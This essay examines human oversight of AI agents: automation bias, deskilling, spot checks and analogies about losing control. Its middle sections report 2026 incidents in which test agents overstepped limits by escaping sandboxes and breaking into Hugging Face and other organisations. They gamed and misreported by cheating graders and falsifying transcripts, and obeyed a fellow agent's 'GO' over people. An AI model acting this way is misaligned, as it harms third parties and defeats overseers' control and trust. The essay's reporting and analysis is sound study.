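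In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

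These figures almost certainly overstate the danger in a hospital. Real systems make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and no patient's health depended on the answers in the study. The bias may also have little to do with AI. When other researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, accuracy fell about equally.

People can also miss what a system fails to mention, which may matter more for anyone who supervises an agent by waiting for its warnings. Sánchez describes a small study of ten British breast-screening readers. When working alone, they caught a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed, compared with 39% when working with it. Teaching people about AI doesn't reliably protect them either. In a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received suggestions with deliberate errors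 still reasoned less accurately. The trial included no untrained physicians, so we can't tell whether they would have done worse.

Besides causing automation bias while people use it, AI may erode their ability to work without it. The evidence on this loss of skill, or deskilling, conflicts. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after. A fall of six percentage points is large for a measure doctors use to judge whether screening prevents cancer. But the study had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

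A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of procedures before and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of procedures before, 39.5% with the AI and 36.3% after. Their rate after was not significantly different from their rate before.

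The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients during the same months, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. The AI also made no clear difference to the experienced Norwegians while they had it, so perhaps they never came to depend on it. The trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss either, because the margin of error for the experienced group allows a drop to roughly 23%. In a much smaller study of six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), trainees who learned with AI later performed better. Together, these studies make deskilling a serious possibility, but they are far from showing that it happens in general.

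People can also lose a skill without losing control. Sailors who use satellite navigation can forget how to steer by the stars and still reach the port they chose. The skills that matter for oversight are those needed to recognise a bad result or to take over when the system fails.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) combine these problems into one argument, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Two of them also wrote the 2025 call for developers not to build fully autonomous agents. The idea goes back to an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare emergency when they must take over.

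A person using an AI agent has to get a job done and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent can produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, while repeatedly asking for permission. The user may grow tired of these requests and start to approve them by rule of thumb. Some experienced developers, for instance, assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passed its tests. As users do less of the work themselves, they may know it less well, which would make later requests harder to judge.

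The last step could make the process reinforce itself, because companies use approvals and similar signals to judge and train their systems. If tired people approve smooth summaries without reading further, training may favour those summaries over ones that reveal a problem. Nobody has to intend this, just as nobody in Oberman's model intends the user to become dependent.

Each step is plausible, but the evidence for the whole sequence is thin. Mitchell and colleagues call the training loop "potential" and report no experiment that demonstrates it. Much of their evidence on declining judgment comes from chatbots, older automation and users' own accounts, and one of the studies they cite measured brain activity in people writing essays. They argue that people won't simply adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because agents act instead of returning results for a person to assess,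 and because agents are improving too fast. In the Claude Code data, however, experienced users did adapt by changing how they supervised, though no one knows how well the new method works.

Their remedies are useful even if the full argument is wrong. Reviewers could write down their own view before seeing the agent's, so that the agent's answer doesn't anchor theirs. Agents could group related changes for review, and software could check whatever needs no judgment, so that people save their attention for decisions that need judgment. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff and have them regularly do the work without AI. The person who approves an agent's output should not profit from approving it or have a quota to meet. Before a large payment, the landlord's assistant could ask her which invoice it matches, because answering takes more thought than clicking "approve".

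Some of these measures conflict with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike designs that reduce over-reliance, and that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could misuse. Firms also buy agents largely to save labour, and every pause reduces that saving. Better logs and explanations would be cheaper, but a tired reviewer may not read them, and an incorrect explanation can still increase trust.

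### When checking less makes sense

It makes sense to check a system less closely after a thousand successes than on the first day. Suppose reading a message takes 50 cents' worth of the landlord's time, and a bad message costs $40 to put right. If one message in 20 is bad, reading each one saves her $2 on average, so she should read them all. If the agent improves until only one in 200 is bad, reading each one saves her 20 cents on average, which is less than the 50 cents it costs, so it would not be complacent to stop reading every message. She should still check a $20,000 order for a new boiler, because at the same error rate that check is worth $100.

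Sweden's MASAI trial is a good example of safely reducing human checks. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two people read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. Sánchez reports that AI cut the reading workload by 44%, while detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. Cancers that surfaced between screenings, which readers might have missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women) than without it (1.76). The trial did not measure deaths, or whether screening found more tumours that would never have done harm. Still, it provides strong support for fewer human checks, because cancers that appear later count against the system whether or not readers were paying attention.

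Few people who use agents have such an independent measure, but spot checks are a partial substitute. Suppose the landlord reads ten of her agent's 400 daily messages, picked at random, and after a month has read 300 and found nothing wrong. If one in 100 of the agent's messages were bad, she would have had only a 5% chance of finding none, so she can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. She learns more about her agent this way, in a few minutes a day, than she would by approving all 400 messages without reading them.

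Spot checks are a good way to estimate how often an agent makes mistakes, but a poor way to stop any particular one. If a single message in the month promises a tenant the whole building, the landlord has a one in 40 chance of having read it. Spot checks can replace step-by-step approval for frequent, small and reversible actions, while large or irreversible ones still need approval or a hard limit. The messages to check also have to be chosen at random. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent that could predict which work people inspect might keep its failures out of that work. An estimate also goes out of date when the company behind the agent changes the model, so the landlord should read more messages after an upgrade, even though the advertised improvement may tempt her to read fewer.

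### Telling justified trust from complacency

Approval rates alone can't show whether people approve more of an agent's actions because it makes fewer mistakes or because they check less carefully. If a reviewer used to reject ten of every 100 actions and now rejects two, her trust is justified if the agent's mistakes have also fallen from ten to two, but she is missing eight if it still makes ten. Review times have the same weakness, because reviewers get faster both when they learn what to look for and when they get bored and stop looking.

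An audit can distinguish justified trust from inattention. Someone who did not approve the actions checks a random sample and counts the errors that got through. If errors become rarer as checking declines, the lighter checking is probably appropriate. A firm can also plant known errors in the agent's output and record how many the reviewer catches, one of the measures that Mitchell and colleagues propose. A reviewer who catches 48 of 50 is still paying attention, however quickly she works. Another test is to compare how people treat small and large decisions. Staff who approve a $50,000 payment as fast as a $50 one have probably stopped considering the stakes.

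Organisations have to collect much of the evidence of an AI system's errors themselves, because a person handling one case at a time may never see the pattern. Doctors at hundreds of American hospitals worked every day with a commercial system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. According to Sánchez, when researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alarms were false.

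Anthropic reports how often people approve a coding agent's actions and how often they interrupt it, but not how many serious mistakes get through in sessions that run without approval. Measuring those mistakes for the same users after 50 sessions and again after 750, on tasks of similar difficulty, would show whether they had learned when to trust the agent or had merely got used to it.

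## Have agents already taken authority they were not given?

Yes. The landlord's agent has only the powers she granted it, but in 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had taken powers they were not given. During tests, the agents reached the open internet and broke into the computers of real organisations. The known harm was limited and people kept or regained control, though they often didn't learn what had happened until weeks or months later.

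### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It gave each agent a practice program to break into and a hidden answer to retrieve. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure the most they could do.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents found ways to reach the internet and leave one another messages. They then broke into OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated independently. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they count roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000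 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Agents soon worked out the hidden answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

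Some agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task. One held back for that reason until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the post as authorisation and went ahead, although no person had given approval. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined in.

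The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. OpenAI (2026) reported in its first statement, which it later updated, that they also used four accounts on other services. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected its agents to the attack the next day. It then deactivated the internal model mainly responsible and paused some of its training. The agents depended on OpenAI's computers to run, so they were not a self-sustaining population.

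*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called the incident the first real-world case of loss of control. OpenAI also failed to use oversight it already had. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who responded to a related outage in July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI also had software that monitored agents' written reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. The company says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

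But monitoring depends on accurate records, and Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed interest in tampering with their own. About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified passages. In the cases the researchers saw, the agents were trying to fool the scoring program rather than people, but people use the same transcripts to reconstruct what happened.

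The investigators took no payment and had access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But they spent only six days at OpenAI and did not check the company's own report.

### Break-ins that nobody noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. Anthropic had asked Claude to break into fictional targets and had told it that it had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm.

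| Model | What it did | Known result | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name | It obtained credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data | It recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a harmful software package on a public registry | Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model entered a security company's infrastructure | It concluded that it was still in a simulation |
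| Internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets | It broke into one company's application | It concluded that the target was real and stopped |

No person intervened during any of these attacks. The registry's automatic security removed the package after about an hour. The earliest incident was in April, but Anthropic found all three only in late July, and the two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

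Anthropic first called these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had misinformed the models about their surroundings and saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still blamed the company's security but also named two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its targets are real. The other was a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The later account is more convincing because a false belief that everything was simulated cannot explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that it was attacking a real company.

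### Smaller incidents and a shelved model

An agent can exceed its authority without being highly capable. Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. The model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police.

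Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused a different unreleased model after it left its test environment and posted to GitHub. In June, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for health statistics, though the government said the agent had not accessed personal information. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI took months to discover two further incidents, which it rated "critical".

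On 26 September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models. Two days later it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the model was much better at completing tasks, but that OpenAI had to weigh this against the model's unauthorised behaviour. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

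The delay counts against the premise that people won't act in time, since OpenAI held back a valuable product. But delaying a release doesn't keep a model contained while the company still runs it internally, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release.

Axios reported a similar concern on 24 November in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*. It said that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had found such models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought this was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Their concern is significant because they know things that outsiders do not, but outsiders cannot check whether it is justified. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it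 safe and that the company might slow down or hold back.

### Are these agents "rogue"?

Some critics think the word "rogue" makes ordinary failures sound like rebellion. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the computer security expert Alan Woodward argues that the agent did what OpenAI had asked, but did it by cheating. Others blame companies for poor security. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the hacker Marcus Hutchins, who called OpenAI's first statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

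The complaint about staged tests is fair in at least one case. In April 2026 many people heard that Claude Mythos Preview had escaped from a test environment. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) explains that researchers had instructed it to try, so its escape showed what it could do but was not unauthorised. The Hugging Face attack was different because OpenAI had asked its agents to attack practice software, not another company. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, criticises commentators for not acknowledging what that attack implies.

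Both sides are partly right. These incidents provide little evidence that the agents were "rogue" in the sense of having their own long-term aims, since they were mostly trying to pass tests. But an agent can exceed its authority without such aims, just as an employee can break into a competitor's office to meet a sales target. Poor security is a better explanation of how the agents got out than of why some continued after recognising that they had no permission.

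There is also evidence that suitable training and safeguards can prevent much of this behaviour. In October 2026 Google reported, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, that its model had not sabotaged safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, but that in rare cases during training it had tried to game its grading. The sabotage result is encouraging, although a model can pass such tests and still misbehave in situations nobody thought to test.

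OpenAI repeated its hacking test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, and found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. This suggests that rewarding cheating can teach a model to exceed its authority, so developers can reduce the risk by fixing their training tasks. They may struggle to fix them all, since Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems in a spring review.

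### When agents work in groups

A group of agents can also do harm when each keeps too closely to its assigned task, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which went beyond theirs. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge cost $500, but a missed case would be fatal. The researchers asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost to $1,000.

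Meeting both goals was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and even a program that treated 27 of them and discharged everyone else would have cost $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

In each team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. The teams' programs generally missed more cases than a single agent's. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On this task, teams seemed to do worse relative to single agents as models improved, but that pattern did not hold on another task. When the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other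 models had gaps of 12 to 17.

Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but much less of the gap in the recommender task. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for the whole system, with the power to change any part of it.

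Limiting each agent to a narrow job is a sensible precaution, but it can leave no agent responsible for the result. The study covers only Claude models and treats a single agent's choice as the correct one. The instructions also included keeping costs low, so a team that saved money was following at least part of them.

Teams of agents face a harder problem when their members work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving everyone with teams in which each person had a separate agent, using five models and 77 scenarios in four settings. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they could not.

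Some agents did nothing. Among Claude Sonnet 5 agents, 66% took any action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents made decisions that belonged to someone else, stopping or shrinking other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Opus 5 agents never did this. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than those without it, so a company that measured only the total work completed might reward agents for overriding one another.

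Teams also did worse than single agents in the other settings, though some of the gaps were easy to close. At a simulated clinic, where patients' agents competed for appointments, Opus 5 teams booked the urgent patient in time and rebooked the displaced one in 70.5% of cases. Clearer instructions raised this to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. In group food orders and trip bookings, a single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as a team did. Agents often placed the order before reading the message that contained the request. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% succeeded, compared with 45.5% when they reran the cases unchanged.

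Paliskara and colleagues designed the scenarios to create conflict over shared resources, so the results do not show how often agents clash in ordinary use. They also used Claude models to judge whether an agent had consent, without checking those judgments against people's. Still, the study identifies a gap in oversight that better supervision of each agent might not close. The landlord could read every message her agent sent and still not know that it had pushed another building's emergency repair off the plumber's calendar.

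### Is the problem getting worse?

Nobody has published the data needed to tell. Arntz (2026), in *OpenAI lost control of AI agents over 80 times, California alleges*, reports on a lawsuit that California brought in November. Even if the allegation is correct, a count of incidents is weak evidence of a trend. If agents perform ten times as many tasks next year and cause three times as many incidents, the rate per task will fall by 70%. Counts also rise when people start looking for incidents, as Anthropic did in July. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes a September report from Axios that the leading companies were examining tens of thousands of episodes, a number that partly depends on how hard they were searching.

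Anthropic found break-ins at real organisations in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that in a separate study by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorised actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. These rates are not comparable, because the institute counted a broader range of unauthorised actions. The incident it reported to Anthropic also involved a model that had deliberately been given internet access. Both rates come from hacking tests, so neither measures how often agents exceed their authority in everyday tasks such as answering email.

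The closest thing to a trend comes from OpenAI, which found that unauthorised communication and complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack. But that was one model, and its training had rewarded some of the cheating. Among Anthropic's three incidents, only the newest model stopped when it recognised a real target. This might suggest that newer models behave better, but three incidents without controlled comparisons are too few to show it.

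Measures of severity are also inconsistent. OpenAI uses its own ratings, such as "critical", while a public monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, labels events as incidents or hazards. The monitor's entry on the Hugging Face attack, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), classes it as an incident because it caused actual disruption. These labels separate actual harm from possible harm, but they are too coarse to show whether the harm is growing.

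Ease of recovery may be the most useful measure for the question of control, and the companies' timelines give some evidence about it. OpenAI's agents left their first unauthorised message on 12 May. The company raised the alarm 68 days later, on 19 July, which led to a full investigation. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest incident. Once the companies knew, they stopped the relevant tests within about a day. These incidents were hard to notice but still easy to stop, and the record leaves out any that nobody has noticed.

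Both companies have since tightened their monitoring. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Anthropic has software that blocks suspected escape attempts during its tests and alerts a person. To show whether control is improving, the companies would need to run the same tests on each new model and publish how many runs went wrong, how much harm those runs caused and how long it took someone to stop them.

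## Are AI agents like an invasive species, a tiger cub or a domestic animal?

Nobody has measured whether people are losing control of AI agents, so much of the debate relies on comparisons with nature. In 1863, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich cite this prediction in *The Selfish Machine?*, and writers have since made comparisons with many other animals.

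| Comparison | Role of AI agents | Role of people | Lesson its users draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive species | A few newcomers | The native species | A newcomer that seems harmless can become impossible to remove |
| Tiger cub | The cub | Its owner | Good behaviour while weak reveals little about behaviour when strong |
| Boiling frog | The rising heat | The frog | People don't react to a danger that grows slowly |
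| Domestic animal | The livestock | The breeder | Whoever controls breeding keeps control |
| Bees | The beekeeper | The bees | A stronger party may look after a weaker one that is useful |
| Symbiosis | The nucleus of a cell | The mitochondria that power it | A tool can become a part its makers cannot live without |

Invasive species, tiger cubs and boiling frogs usually appear in warnings, while domestic animals and bees usually appear in reassurances. Symbiosis appears in both.

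### Invasive species

Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, told Fox News Digital in 2023 that in the long run AIs "could be thought of as an invasive species". According to the Genetic Literacy Project (2023), he expected companies to start by letting AI draft emails and end by letting it make strategic decisions with very little oversight. The comparison supports the premise that correction eventually stops being feasible, just as someone might be able to remove a new weed but not one that has spread across a county.

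Biologists divide an invasion into introduction, establishment and spread (Haubrock and colleagues, 2026). First, people carry a species beyond its native range, by accident or on purpose. In 1935, for example, sugar researchers released cane toads in Queensland to eat beetles that were damaging the crop. A species is established once its population can sustain itself without new arrivals, and it may then spread, as the toads did across northern Australia. Before spreading, it may go through a lag phase, when it stays rare or local and does little noticeable harm. One possible reason is that individuals in a small population struggle to find mates. This is a form of the Allee effect, which *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) applies to AI.

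Most introduced species never become a serious problem. Scientific Frontline's *What Is* (2026) describes a "ten percent rule". About a tenth of the species that people transport survive the journey and enter the new environment. About a tenth of those become established, and about a tenth of the established species become invasive, meaning they spread aggressively and cause significant damage. By this rule, about one in 1,000 transported species becomes invasive. These are round numbers, and the real proportions vary between groups of species.

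This low base rate is a reason not to be alarmed by any single introduction. If all we know about a beetle is that someone has released it in a new country, the rule puts the chance of an invasion at about 1%. But if each introduction has an independent 1% chance of causing an invasion, the chance of at least one after *n* introductions is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. The book chapter *Invasion Science 1.0* reports that the number of established non-native species is still rising worldwide, with no sign of slowing. Likewise, someone could be right not to worry about almost any particular AI product and still expect one of them to cause serious trouble.

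The lag phase, on the other hand, is a reason not to be reassured by early calm. Suppose one in ten established species will become invasive, and invasive species always stay quiet for their first ten years. After a quiet decade, the chance that a given species will become invasive is still 10%. If half of invasive species instead cause visible trouble within ten years, a quiet decade lowers the chance to about 5%. Calm is evidence of safety only if trouble would probably have appeared by now. Nobody knows how long trouble would take to appear with AI agents, so a few years of mostly safe use may be weak evidence of safety.

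The comparison is weakest at the establishment stage. Cane toads feed themselves and breed without anyone's help, while an AI agent runs on a computer that somebody pays for. Even the agents that attacked Hugging Face depended on OpenAI's computers. The 1% figure doesn't apply to AI either, because nobody has counted AI introductions or settled whether an introduction means a new model, a new product or each of a million copies. Copies of one model also aren't independent, since they tend to share the same flaws.

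Today's agents are less like an invasive species than a greenhouse plant, which can fill the building but dies if the owner turns off the heating. The owner may still come to depend on the plant too much to let it die.

### The tiger cub

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, compares people to the owner of a "really cute tiger cub". In CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, he says the owner should worry unless they can be very sure the grown tiger won't want to kill them.

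The tiger cub comparison is a good argument against relying on an agent's early record. A cub can't do much damage, so its owner learns little from months of safe play about living with an adult tiger. Similarly, if a landlord's AI agent has only drafted replies, its good record is poor evidence of how it would handle her bank account, because it has never had the chance to misspend her money.

But the comparison assumes that more capable AI will be dangerous, which is what it is meant to show. We know what adult tigers are like because people have observed many of them, but nobody has observed an AI system far more capable than people at everything. If Hinton had chosen a Labrador puppy, which also grows larger and stronger, the conclusion would have been the opposite. A cub also grows up whether or not its owner is ready, while developers have to build each stronger model and can test it,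 retrain it or hold it back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

Hinton has since made a more hopeful comparison. In August 2025 Fortune (2025) reported his idea of giving AI "maternal instincts", which would make AI the parent and people the baby. He also puts the risk at 10% to 20%, but that number doesn't come from either comparison, and it isn't always clear what it refers to. CBS News reports it as the chance that AI takes control from people, while Fortune reports it as the chance that AI displaces them and wipes them out.

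### The boiling frog

In the story, a frog jumps out of hot water but stays in cool water that someone slowly heats until the frog cooks. Real frogs try to get out when the water becomes uncomfortable. People tell the story to support the premises that every step looks reasonable and that nobody acts in time.

The boiling frog story could be true of people even though it is false of frogs, but it probably describes the wrong mechanism. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) tells a more realistic fictional story. In it, overseers check an AI system's work carefully at first, then drop the checks to save effort as months or years pass without a need for correction. After a company's AI has produced successful adverts from detailed instructions for a year, the company starts simply asking for a new campaign. Later it may give the system access to bank accounts and the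 power to hire and fire.

Unlike a frog that hasn't noticed the water heating up, the managers in this story know they are checking less. They approved every change themselves, and they have a year of good results to justify it. Warning them that they are checking less would therefore do little. They would need a reason to think the next step was riskier than the last.

People also have more control than the frog, since agents gain permissions only when someone grants them or fails to stop them from taking more. And they can measure slow changes they cannot feel, as they did with the thinning of the ozone layer.

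### Domestic and feral animals

People have lived with large, strong animals for thousands of years without losing control of them. An essay published by Human Progress attributes this to control over their breeding. Animals are domestic if people decide which of them breed, and feral if they escape and breed freely again. House cats are only partly domestic by this standard, because most of them roam. Dogs seldom attack their owners because breeders have selected ruthlessly against it. But some breeders have selected for aggression towards other animals, so the result depends on what the breeder wants.

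Boudry and Friederich apply the same reasoning to AI. Developers decide which systems to keep, and they can choose docile and obedient ones, so even fierce competition between companies won't necessarily produce selfish AI. They agree with the biologists who study "evolvable AI" that superintelligent systems reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger, but the two groups disagree about how close that is.

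It's useful to check who controls reproduction, but controlling reproduction doesn't mean controlling every trait. Irish farmers grew the Lumper potato because it produced a lot of food on poor soil, but it turned out to be especially vulnerable to the blight that led to the Great Famine. Likewise, OpenAI didn't set out to create agents that would attack another company, but its training had rewarded some cheating. Those agents were still domestic in the sense that OpenAI could decide whether to run more of them, but domestic animals can also be dangerous, as a bull that kills a farmer shows.

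Domestication doesn't prevent dependence. A dairy farmer controls the cows but still needs them. Similarly, a firm could use perfectly obedient agents and find, ten years later, that none of its staff could do the work or tell whether the agents were doing it well. The comparison with domestic animals therefore offers some reassurance about agents running wild, but none about people delegating too much to them.

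### Does AI lack a survival instinct?

In *The Resource Frame*, an essay revised in January 2026, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues for treating AI as a pool of capabilities that people can shape, combine and direct. He thinks it is a mistake to imagine AI as a creature at all, as the comparisons to toads, tigers and dogs do.

His argument depends on the difference between natural selection and machine learning. Natural selection acts on whole organisms. Every animal comes from an unbroken line of ancestors that survived long enough to reproduce, so staying alive is a precondition for everything else it does. Machine learning instead adjusts the numbers inside a model to improve its performance on tasks, using the model's errors to determine each adjustment, and researchers keep the designs and training methods that work best. The process doesn't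 normally reward a system for continuing to exist.

Drexler adds that one AI product may combine dozens of models that each run for a single task and then stop, so there may be no lasting individual to preserve. He expects that AI systems will, by default, act when someone gives them a task or a role and have no drive of their own to survive.

He compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals, but doesn't conclude that AI is safe. He worries that systems selected to please people could weaken human judgment and independence, much as social media designed to hold attention has done harm. He accepts that models can learn self-preserving behaviour from human writing, but thinks developers can change this behaviour.

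The best reply to Drexler is that a system can have a reason to protect itself without having a survival instinct. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." A machine with the goal of fetching coffee would fail if it were switched off, whatever its history. Drexler agrees that this reasoning is correct for systems that act on final goals, but he objects when people apply it to any sufficiently intelligent system.

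But developers now build agents to pursue goals over longer and longer tasks. These goals may be temporary and narrow, which makes the reply weaker than it would be for a machine with one permanent goal. Still, a narrow goal such as passing a test can be enough to cause harm, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

Hendrycks also describes how selection could act on whole AI systems. Suppose a firm has one system that is easy to switch off and another that is tightly integrated into its daily operations. The firm is more likely to switch off the first, so over time it accumulates systems that are hard to remove, even if none of them has a drive to survive.

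Drexler argues that the burden of proof is on the pessimists. He says they have to show that every sufficiently capable system becomes dangerous, while he only has to show that some designs stay steerable. For example, AI could draft several plans, people could choose one, and other AI systems could carry out narrow parts of it with limited authority and money. Drexler gives good reasons to think that capable AI need not be dangerous. Such designs would refute the claim that catastrophe is inevitable, but not the argument about gradual loss of control, because people might not use them. Branwen's argument about delays suggests that a firm that waits for a person to choose may lose business to one that doesn't.

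### Bees and beekeepers

Some optimists accept that AI may become more powerful than people but argue that this need not be a disaster. People could do terrible damage to honeybees, but they look after them because bees make honey and pollinate crops. If people provided something that AI systems needed, those systems might have a similar reason to look after people. Optimists also point out that species often cooperate, avoid one another or ignore one another. But indifference can be deadly too, as when someone clears a rainforest and kills the beetles that live there without having anything against them.

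The comparison only works if people are hard to replace. Farmers kept large numbers of working horses until tractors could do the work more cheaply. The Scientific American opinion article *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* describes two hypothetical countries run by AI, where people no longer contribute much to the economy. One country focuses on keeping its people happy, while the other invests in resources and technology, becomes stronger and might take over the first. The article recommends that people stay economically useful, which may be difficult if AI can do almost any job.

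Even if people did stay useful, the comparison with bees is reassuring only about survival, not about control. A beekeeper decides where the hive stands and how much honey to take. The bees may do well, but they can't change the arrangement. Anyone who uses this comparison to argue that people will be all right is accepting that people will lose control.

### Could people and AI merge into one organism?

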